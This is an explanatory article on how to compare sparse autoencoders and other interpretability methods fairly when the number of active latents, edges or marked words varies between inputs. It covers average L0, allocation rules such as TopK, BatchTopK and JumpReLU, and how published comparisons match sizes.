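# Comparing interpretability methods fairly when explanation size varies by input

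## What an explanation budget is and why it differs between inputs

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations to choose one word, too many for anyone to follow. Interpretability methods therefore explain the model's behavior using only a few parts, such as internal features, connections within the network, or highlighted words of the text. The number of parts a method may use to explain an input is its explanation budget. More parts usually allow an explanation to match the model more closely, so researchers who compare two methods have to take their budgets into account, which they mostly do by comparing averages.

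Two methods can have the same average explanation size but give explanations of very different sizes on individual inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of learned features. The older kind, TopK, uses the same number of features on every token (a word or a piece of a word). If that number is 32, TopK uses 32 features even on the marker that opens a text, where the model has almost no information yet, as the earlier forum post *BatchTopK* pointed out. The newer kind, BatchTopK, also averages 32, so a results table lists both methods at 32, but it uses a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

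### Activations, latents and L0

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, the list has 768 numbers. The activation depends on context as well as on the token, so the lists for "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "savings" start out the same and diverge over later layers.

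The numbers in the list rarely mean anything individually. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in the list, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concepts mostly don't interfere with each other because only a few are present on any one input. If that is right, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, and the task is to find that set.

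A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to do this. It works in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of mostly zero values:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $f_i(x)$ belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE with its own direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The second equation is the weighted sum $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$. If only latents 7 and 912 have non-zero values on some token, say 3.1 and 0.4, then the SAE's reconstruction of that token's activation is $3.1\,d_7 + 0.4\,d_{912}$ plus the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. The full set of directions is called the dictionary, and the number of directions is its width $D$. Bussmann and colleagues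 used widths from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 Small, four to 32 times the length of the activation. Many papers call latents "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs, use "latent" for what the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concept that the language model supposedly represents, since the two may differ.

The allocation rule $\sigma$ determines which latents keep their values and which are set to zero. The two methods from the opening comparison differ in this rule. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token, while BatchTopK pools the values from a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the largest $n \times k$, regardless of which tokens they come from. A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold and keeps any value above it. Under BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the number of latents kept depends on the token.

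A latent is active on an input when $f_i(x) > 0$. The per-input size $k(x)$ is the number of active latents on input $x$, where each token in its context counts as one input. Mathematicians write this count as $\|f(x)\|_0$, hence the name L0. Average L0, often shortened to "L0" in papers, is the mean of $k(x)$ over a body of text. The count ignores strength, so a latent at 0.01 adds as much to L0 as a latent at 50. It also changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to train on directly. Researchers trained many earlier SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the values instead, then measured L0 after training. This penalty can make the values too small. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that with a penalty weight of one, a single latent that should reproduce the value 1 settles at ½.

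Even the average depends on which tokens are included. Lieberum and colleagues exclude start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. Bussmann and colleagues include the start-of-text token in their histogram for BatchTopK, where it causes a visible peak at the low end.

### How closely an explanation fits

Size is half of any comparison. The other half is fit, and for SAEs there are three common measures of it.

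Reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation and its rebuilt version, $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Its raw value means little, because activations in one layer can be many times longer than in another. Variance explained removes the scale:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|^2$$

The denominator is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If that error is 100 and the SAE's error is 20, the SAE explains 80 per cent of the variance. Some papers instead report the other 20 per cent, the fraction of variance unexplained.

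Loss recovered asks about consequences. Researchers run the language model, swap the real activation for the SAE's reconstruction partway through, and let the rest of the model carry on. They then look at the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Write $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}$ for the loss of the untouched model, $\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}}$ for the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $\mathrm{CE}_{0}$ for the loss with the activation set to all zeros:

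$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{0} - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{orig}}}$$

Loss recovered is 100 per cent for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs zeros. If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the SAE and 10.0 with zeros, loss recovered is about 97 per cent. This figure looks excellent partly because zeroing an activation raises the loss so much. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to report the plain increase in loss, which is 0.2 here.

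The measures can disagree. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at several places in the Gemma 2 models, including the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Variance unexplained was roughly the same at each place, but the increase in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream. They conjecture that a small error in the residual stream matters more because everything downstream passes through it.

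Papers report all three measures as averages over tokens, as they do L0. Each trained SAE is therefore one point on a plot of average fit against average size, and a series of SAEs trained at different sizes forms a trade-off curve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compare such curves when they report that their Gated SAEs need half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. How an SAE divides its latents among tokens affects the plot only through the average fit.

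### The same problem in circuits and highlighted words

SAEs describe a model's state at one place. Circuits describe the route by which information travels through it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components (attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward blocks that follow them). An edge is a connection along which one node's output reaches another, and a circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that supposedly carries out some behaviour. A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should finish with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers feed the model a contrasting input, for instance one in which Mary does the giving, and overwrite everything outside the circuit with the values from that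 second run. Faithfulness is the share of the original behaviour that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the contrasting one, $N$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component overwritten. If the full model's preference is 4, the fully overwritten model's is −4, and the circuit's is 2.4, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8. The formula doesn't restrict faithfulness to between 0 and 1, and on single prompts it often falls outside that range.

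The size of a circuit is its number of edges. As long as researchers look for one circuit per task, every input gets the same size by construction. The question of budgets returns once they trace a circuit for each prompt. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, set an explicit edge budget that is the same for every prompt. In a version of Llama 3.2 with 386,713 edges, they found that 1.3 per cent of them, about 5,000, recovered some 60 per cent of the model's behaviour on an average exam question. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, let the size float. Their method strips signals from an attention head's input until the head's attention to a given token falls below a threshold, and the stripped signals become the edges. In the model Gemma-2 2B this gave a mean of 215 edges on sentences like the one about Mary and John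 and a mean of 7 on a task about choosing a pronoun. Over an equal mix of both tasks the mean would be 111, which describes neither. (An edge in this method is a single signal at a particular token, finer than an edge in Wu and Barez's graph, so the counts do not compare across the two papers at all.)

Highlighted-word explanations are the oldest and simplest of the three. If a classifier labels a film review positive, the explanation marks the words responsible. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call the marked words a rationale and test it by deleting words from the text. If deleting the marked words lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.30, the rationale's comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.60. If the marked words alone still give 0.85, the rationale is nearly sufficient. Size is the number of marked words, and simply marking more words can improve comprehensiveness.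 Texts also vary in length, with averages in the ERASER datasets ranging from 16 to 4,761 tokens per document. Practitioners commonly mark a fixed share of each text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, set out to choose a length for each text instead. A fixed share gives longer texts a larger budget in words, since 20 per cent is about four words of an 18-word sentence and 61 words of a 305-word passage.

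### What an average leaves out

A small table can show which of an SAE's four latents are active on each token of a four-token text that begins with the start marker. A 1 means that the latent is active on that token. In the first version of the table, every token has two active latents.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | k(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
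| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| old | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Times active | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Firing rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

In the second, the tokens get different numbers.

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | k(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| old | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
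| bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Times active | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Firing rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

Each row sum is $k(x)$ for one token. Each column sum, divided by the number of tokens, is a latent's firing rate $p_i$, the share of tokens on which it is active. Both tables contain eight 1s over four tokens, so both have an average L0 of 2, and in both the firing rates add up to 2 as well. They always do. Adding the 1s row by row gives the same total as adding them column by column:

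$$\text{average L0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x} k(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The identity needs no assumption about whether latents are active independently of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, rely on the same relation when they build artificial data with 16,384 known features. They choose how often each feature occurs, with base rates from 40 per cent down to 0.05 per cent, and the resulting average of 34 active features per sample follows from those choices. The mean rate is about 0.2 per cent.

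In the second table, unlike the first, the number of active latents varies between inputs, with four for "bridge" and one for "The". Firing rates determine the mean of $k(x)$ but not its spread, which depends on which latents are active together. If latents were independent, the variance of $k(x)$ would be $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, which is never more than the average L0. At an average of 32, the standard deviation would then be at most 5.7, and a token with 80 active latents would be more than eight standard deviations above the mean. BatchTopK has such tokens, so its latents must tend to be active together. TopK has the opposite tendency, because one latent can become active only if another drops out.

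In the first table, activity is spread unevenly across latents. Latent 1 is active on every token and takes up half the total budget, although the mere fact that it is active doesn't help distinguish one token from another. Real SAEs have similar latents. Lieberum and colleagues measured how often each latent in their SAEs was active and found a cluster with extremely high rates, separate from the many that were rarely active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent "dense" if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Ten latents that were each active on half of all tokens would contribute 5 to the average L0, regardless of how active the thousands of others were. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also found signs that, in one SAE with an average L0 of 750, some latents were active too often and others not often enough.

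Two methods with equal averages may differ in how they divide parts among inputs and in which parts contribute most, and researchers disagree about what a fair comparison should hold equal. Some would equalise average size and let each method divide the total among inputs freely. Others would equalise size on every input, so that no method can use 80 parts on a token where another uses 32. A third approach fixes faithfulness and asks which method reaches that level with the smallest explanation. A fourth measures size in bits, the length of the message needed to transmit an explanation, because a part from a large dictionary takes more bits to specify than a part from a small one. The last approach equalises nothing and judges methods by results, either on practical tasks, as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) mostly does, or by whether they recover features that the experimenter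 planted, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do.

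## Comparing at equal average size and letting each method divide its budget

Most published comparisons of SAEs hold average L0 equal and let each method divide its latents among tokens. There is good reason for this, because inputs differ in how much there is to explain. A word in the middle of a legal argument may carry a topic, a grammatical role and a tone, while the start marker has none of these.

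Reading time is another reason to compare methods at equal average size. If every latent takes the same time to look up, the total time for a given set of tokens depends only on the average L0. Suppose someone reads the explanations of 1,000 tokens and needs ten seconds per latent. At an average L0 of 32, they have to look up 32,000 latents, which takes about 89 hours whether every token has 32 latents or half have 4 and the other half 60.

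Giving longer explanations to the tokens that need them is also a merit, and a comparison that forces every token's explanation to the same size hides it. With the same dictionary and perfect selection of latents, letting a method divide its budget freely can lower the total error but never raise it, because an equal division is still allowed.

### Two inputs and eight latents

To see where the saving comes from, suppose an SAE can use eight latents in total across two activations. Each latent halves the remaining error, so after $k$ latents the error is $8/2^k$ on the easy activation and $64/2^k$ on the hard one.

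| Latents used | Error, easy input | Gain from last latent | Error, hard input | Gain from last latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | – | 64 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

An even split gives each input four latents and leaves a total error of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Moving one latent from the easy input to the hard one raises the easy input's error by 0.5 and lowers the hard input's by 2, so a split of three and five leaves a total of 1 + 2 = 3. Moving a second latent raises the easy input's error by 1 and lowers the hard input's by 1, so the total stays at 3 with a split of two and six. Moving a third, for a split of one and seven, brings the total back to 4.5.

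The general rule is that the best division equalises marginal gains. Write $E_x(k)$ for the error on input $x$ with $k$ latents. The task is to choose the sizes $k(x)$ so as to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_x E_x(k(x)) \quad \text{while } \sum_x k(x) \text{ stays fixed.}$$

If each additional latent lowers an input's error by less than the one before, the solution uses the same threshold $\lambda$ for every input, adding latents until the next one would lower that input's error by less than $\lambda$. If the threshold differed between inputs, moving a latent from an input where it lowers error less to one where it lowers error more would reduce the total error. In the example, $\lambda$ is 1.

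*Priors in Time* (2025), a study of the assumptions built into SAEs, describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK using Lagrange multipliers, which here measure the value of one more latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input because each input has its own fixed budget, whereas BatchTopK has one multiplier for the whole batch. In the even split above, a fifth latent would be worth 0.25 on the easy input and 2 on the hard one, so the two multipliers differ by a factor of eight.

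The better division raises the error on the easy input from 0.5 to 1. Whether that is acceptable depends on how error is measured. As a share of the error before any latents are used, the even split leaves 6.25 per cent on both inputs. Using three latents on the easy input and five on the hard one leaves 12.5 per cent and about 3 per cent, which is slightly worse on average. The uneven split scores better on variance explained, which is calculated from total error divided by total variance, but someone who wants every token explained about equally well would choose the even split.

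### How BatchTopK finds a division

BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values in a batch of $n$ tokens, so it doesn't require an estimate of how hard each token is. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. With a dictionary of 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, each batch has about 50 million values, and BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of them.

Keeping the largest values can produce the best division. If the SAE's directions all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, a latent with value $v$ lowers the squared error by $v^2$, so the largest values give the largest gains. The gains in the table then correspond to values of 2, 1.4, 1 and so on for the easy input, and 5.7, 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1 for the hard one. BatchTopK with $n = 2$ and $k = 4$ keeps the eight largest, which gives the easy input three latents and the hard one five, or two and six, depending on how it breaks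 the tie between the two 1s. The hard input here is a longer activation with the same profile, so an input can get more latents just because its activation is longer. Real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, and their directions overlap, so a large value suggests a large gain but doesn't guarantee one.

The batch becomes a nuisance once training is over. A token's explanation would depend on which other tokens happened to be in the batch: next to 4,095 tokens with strong latents, it might lose latents that it would keep in duller company. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule at inference, when the trained SAE is in use, with one global threshold. They record the smallest value that survives in each of a number of batches and take the average:

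$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\text{smallest surviving value}\big]$$

If the smallest values kept in three batches are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the threshold is 1.0, and from then on a latent is active whenever its value exceeds 1.0. This two-stage design has become standard. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE it trains, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes BatchTopK in the same way. The average number of active latents is exactly $k$ in every training batch, but it varies with the text once the threshold is used.

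### How JumpReLU finds a division

JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start, one for each latent, and learns them. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the SAE to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The second term adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. When $\lambda = 0.01$, a latent is worth keeping on a token only if it lowers the squared error on that token by more than 0.01.

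Learning the thresholds is awkward, because training works by measuring how the loss responds to small changes. On any single token, a slightly higher threshold usually changes nothing, and occasionally it switches a latent off and the loss jumps. Averaged over all text, though, the loss changes smoothly, since some small share of tokens always has a value close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how fast it changes:

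$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x) \,\big|\, \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

$\pi_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ before the threshold applies, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of such values at the threshold. $I_i(x)$ is the squared error that the latent removes when its value is at the threshold. Suppose borderline uses of a latent remove 0.015 of squared error on average and the penalty per use is 0.01. The derivative is then positive, so raising the threshold would increase the loss, and training lowers the threshold to admit more borderline uses. If they remove only 0.006, training raises the threshold. In practice, the estimate uses only tokens whose value falls in a narrow window around the threshold, 0.001 wide in these experiments.

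Each latent's threshold settles where the average gain from a borderline use equals $\lambda$, which is the same for every latent. JumpReLU thus also equalises marginal gains, but only on average over each latent's borderline tokens. If the directions were perpendicular and of length one, the gain at the threshold would be $\theta_i^2$, so every threshold would equal $\sqrt{\lambda}$ and JumpReLU would become BatchTopK with its global threshold. In real dictionaries the thresholds can differ, which helps if some latents take larger values than others.

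Researchers who train a JumpReLU SAE this way set a penalty per active latent and count the active latents after training, rather than fixing their number in advance. The same is true of a variant in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which replaces the count with a smooth penalty. This penalty is the hyperbolic tangent of each latent's scaled value, so it is near zero for weakly active latents and levels off for strongly active ones. The variant also lets the penalty and the thresholds influence all the SAE's weights during training, whereas the penalty in the original design affects only the thresholds.

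### Matching tokens to latents

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) treats dividing the budget as a problem of matching tokens to latents, where a latent that is active on a token counts as a match. The SAE may make at most $M$ matches in a batch and should choose those that leave the smallest error. Existing and new allocation rules then differ only in the constraints they add. A batch of three tokens with a budget of three matches is enough to show how the rules differ. The numbers are the values before any rule applies.

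| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

TopK gives each token one match by picking the largest value in each row: 9, 6 and 3. Latent 1 is active on all three tokens, and the other two latents are inactive. Feature Choice gives each latent one match by picking the largest value in each column: 9, 7 and 2. Token A has two latents, token B none and token C one. Mutual Choice has neither constraint and picks the three largest values overall: 9, 7 and 6. Token A has two latents, B one and C none. A results table would list all three rules with an average L0 of 1.

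In terms of the earlier tables of active latents, TopK fixes every row sum, Feature Choice fixes every column sum, and Mutual Choice fixes only the grand total. Mutual Choice is essentially BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at the same time. Feature Choice is a different idea, because it settles each latent's firing rate in advance and lets $k(x)$ follow. Equal quotas work badly. When Ayonrinde examined existing SAEs, firing rates fell roughly in inverse proportion to a latent's rank, much as word frequencies do in English, so the quotas follow that pattern:

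$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $i$ is the latent's rank. For GPT-2 the fit gave $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$. Uniform quotas lowered loss recovered by more than 10 per cent by comparison. Since every latent gets its share of each batch, Feature Choice also avoids "dead" latents, which never become active and waste part of the dictionary.

Picking the largest values assumes that the larger a latent's value, the more it contributes to the reconstruction, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The informal argument is that the directions have length one, so a latent's value is the length of what it adds to the reconstruction. If different latents rarely cancel each other, a small value can't change the error much. But a latent with a small value may still be crucial in some contexts, and values of different latents may not be on the same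 scale. TopK relies on the heuristic within each token, while BatchTopK and Mutual Choice also rely on it to compare values between tokens.

### What the freedom gains at equal averages

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text for each. With dictionary width fixed, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and raised the language model's loss less, on both models and at all three average sizes tested (16, 32 and 64). At an average of 32 on GPT-2, the advantage held for most of the dictionary widths they tried. The two kinds of SAE shared their training data, settings and auxiliary loss, so the allocation rule is the only obvious explanation for the gap. The rule may help in two ways, because BatchTopK divides its latents among inputs differently and, by doing so throughout training, also learns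 a different dictionary.

The comparison with JumpReLU was mixed. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and raised the model's loss by less at all three sizes. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower reconstruction error at every size, but it raised the loss by less only at size 16. JumpReLU raised the loss by less at 32 and 64. Both rules let size vary, so this comparison tests how to divide a budget and how to train, and gives little evidence about whether to allow uneven division at all.

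Like BatchTopK, Ayonrinde's SAEs gave different tokens different numbers of latents. On layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, with all activations scaled to the same length, the number of latents per token had a main peak, where most tokens clustered, and a second peak at a lower count of about ten, produced by the start-of-text token. Ayonrinde considers even ten too many, since that token's activation never changes and a single latent could reproduce it. Both Mutual Choice and Feature Choice recovered more of the model's loss than TopK at equal average size. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Bussmann and colleagues, because Ayonrinde also introduced a new auxiliary loss that rescues little-used latents. Feature Choice was a second training stage for SAEs already trained with Mutual Choice.

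Other groups' rankings suggest that how a method divides its budget is one of several factors that affect its performance. Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. At average sizes below 100, BatchTopK had the best trade-off curve, followed by TopK and then JumpReLU. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences faded. TopK uses the same explanation size for every input, so its lead over JumpReLU, which lets the size vary, is evidence against the view that variable size is what matters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found JumpReLU as good as TopK or slightly better, but they used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries twice as wide, and trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for Karvonen and colleagues. The difference in training alone could be enough to reverse the order of two methods that perform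 similarly.

### How researchers match the averages

To compare SAEs at equal average size, researchers can choose $k$ directly for TopK and BatchTopK, but for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty they have to search for the penalty that gives the right average. Bussmann and colleagues tried penalties until JumpReLU averaged near 16, 32 and 64 active latents. The right values were 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. To make explanations four times as long, they had to divide the penalty by 5 on GPT-2 Small and by 20 on Gemma 2 2B, so a penalty that works for one model is a poor guide for another. They left JumpReLU out of their comparison across dictionary widths because they could not hold its average at 32 active latents.

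The usual remedy is to sweep over several penalties and compare whole trade-off curves instead of single points. Karvonen and colleagues aim for 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 active latents and accept that penalty-trained SAEs may miss these targets. A near miss does little harm on a curve but matters more when a study needs individual SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the SAEs closest to 20, 75 and 150 active latents for their test with human raters, and Bussmann and colleagues object that this compared SAEs of significantly different sizes.

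Training can also aim at a target size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues propose to replace the price per latent with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs came out close to their targets, with a trade-off curve similar to that of the ordinary penalty. The formula has a catch, however. It applies to each input $x$ separately, and averaging it over inputs gives

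$$\lambda\left[\left(\frac{\text{average L0}}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(k(x))}{(L_0^{\text{target}})^2}\right]$$

The first term penalizes an average size that misses the target, and the second penalizes any variation in size between inputs. Two JumpReLU SAEs with the same average may spread their latents differently across inputs because they were trained with different losses.

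Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this with an automatic controller that adjusts the price during training and looks only at the average. It multiplies the penalty by a factor $m$ and updates $m$ after every batch:

1. It keeps a running average $\bar\ell$ of the batch L0, giving 99 per cent of the weight to the old estimate and 1 per cent to the new batch, so that a single odd batch has little effect.
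2. It computes a step from the relative distance to the target $\ell^*$:

$$\Delta = 0.0003 \times g \times \tanh\!\left(10\,\left|\frac{\bar\ell - \ell^*}{\ell^*}\right|\right)$$

3. If $\bar\ell$ is above the target, it multiplies $m$ by $1 + \Delta$, which makes latents dearer. If $\bar\ell$ is below, it multiplies $m$ by $1 - \Delta$.

The factor $g$ is normally 1, but it drops to 0.01 while L0 is already moving towards the target, because the controller would otherwise overshoot. With a target of 25 and a running average of 30, the relative distance is 0.2 and $\Delta$ is about 0.00029. If L0 stayed at 30 for a thousand batches, the penalty would rise by about a third. The $\tanh$ caps the step, so the penalty can't change too sharply even if an SAE starts with thousands of active latents. The multiplier $m$ always stays between 0.01 and 100. When average L0 was matched this way on the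 artificial data, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well.

The average that matters is the one on the evaluation text, which can differ from the target met in training. Karvonen and colleagues train on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens, then measure L0 again on OpenWebText, a set of web pages, in stretches of 128. L0 can change because different text activates different latents, and because a larger share of tokens in shorter stretches has little context before it. BatchTopK also uses a threshold at evaluation instead of its batch rule, so its average L0 need not equal $k$.

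Excluding special tokens from the evaluation also shifts the average. Suppose BatchTopK averages 32 latents per token over stretches of 128 tokens and uses only one on the start marker. If the evaluation leaves out the marker, as Karvonen and colleagues do, the average over the other 127 tokens is 4,095/127, or about 32.2. TopK stays at 32 either way. This bias is tiny, but it favours BatchTopK if the results table lists both methods under their training target. It grows if an SAE uses few latents on many tokens that the evaluation ignores.

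Papers from 2026 still report little about size beyond the average. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose a constraint that ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction. They support it with comparisons "across matched sparsity levels measured by L0". For the older penalty-trained SAEs, they obtained these levels by sweeping four penalties. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) identifies its BatchTopK baselines only by their target average of 400, 600 or 800.

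He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, released a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They point out that the number of active latents can adapt to each token, unlike in TopK. They measure size by average L0 and plot quality against their two training targets, 80 and 160. Doubling the target hardly changed the variance explained, but it generally reduced the damage to the model's loss. Poorly matched average L0s would therefore barely affect a comparison of variance explained but would distort a comparison of loss.

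## Giving every input the same budget

The simplest way to match explanation sizes is to explain every input with the same number of parts. Two SAEs that use exactly 32 latents on every token give explanations of the same size on any text, so researchers don't have to search for a penalty or decide which tokens to count.

A fixed size also limits how long any single explanation can get. People often consult an explanation to understand one particular output. If the token they are looking at has 80 active latents, an average of 32 doesn't help them. Only studies of human readers can measure how much harder 80 latents are to read, though.

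For researchers who want better features, the main advantage of a fixed size is that it rules out differences in how many latents each token gets as an explanation of the results. If BatchTopK and TopK use the same number of latents only on average, BatchTopK's lower error could come from its dictionary or from how it divides latents among tokens. Someone looking for a latent that detects legal language cares about the dictionary. If both SAEs use 32 latents on every token, a lower error has to come from the dictionary's directions or from how well the encoder picks and scales them.

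### TopK and its training size

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted TopK from a 2013 design and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Keeping the $k$ largest values fixes the size, so training minimises only the reconstruction error and an auxiliary term that revives dead latents. The code also removes negative values, so a token could end up with fewer than $k$ latents, but in practice the $k$ largest values are almost always positive.

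Gao and colleagues claim that setting L0 directly has several benefits. One is that, without a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, nothing pushes those values towards zero. To check this, they fixed the set of active latents in trained SAEs and solved for the values that gave the lowest error. These values were larger on average than the encoder's own for penalty-trained SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs. TopK also had a better trade-off curve than penalty-trained SAEs, and its advantage grew with dictionary width.

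The other benefit is convenience. To compare all methods at exactly 128 latents, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between trained SAEs for every method except TopK. With TopK they could train SAEs at chosen sizes and fit a formula for the error, measured as the fraction of variance unexplained. For GPT-4 they obtained

$$L(D,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln D - 0.042\ln k \ln D} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

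where $D$ is the dictionary width. With 131,072 latents in the dictionary, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 at $k = 32$ and 0.37 at $k = 64$. It holds only for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the length of the activation.

However, a TopK SAE adapts to the $k$ it trains with. When Gao and colleagues changed $k$ after training, the reconstruction error kept falling slightly past the training value, then rose substantially as they admitted more latents. They describe this as a kind of overfitting. This is likely because training sets the values outside the top $k$ to zero, so the encoder isn't trained to make them useful on that token. The language model's loss worsened less than the reconstruction did.

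Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, the SAE reconstructs each activation in training once from 32 latents and once from 128, and the second error counts for an eighth as much. Adding latents then improved reconstruction at every size tested, but the SAE did slightly worse at $k$ itself than one trained with plain TopK. Testing a plain TopK SAE with far more latents than it was trained to use would therefore make its dictionary look worse than it is.

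### Latents that simple inputs don't need

The main objection to a fixed size is that it gives simple inputs, such as the start marker, latents they don't need. Ayonrinde considers the fixed $k$ a key drawback of TopK, and Bussmann and colleagues call it too restrictive. Even Gao and colleagues think it "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average number of latents.

Defenders of a fixed size can reply that the surplus is a flaw in the explanation, not in the comparison. Both SAEs have the same surplus on the start marker, and the test can still show which has the better 32 latents elsewhere. Researchers can also choose a dictionary at a fixed explanation size and then use it with a threshold that drops the surplus.

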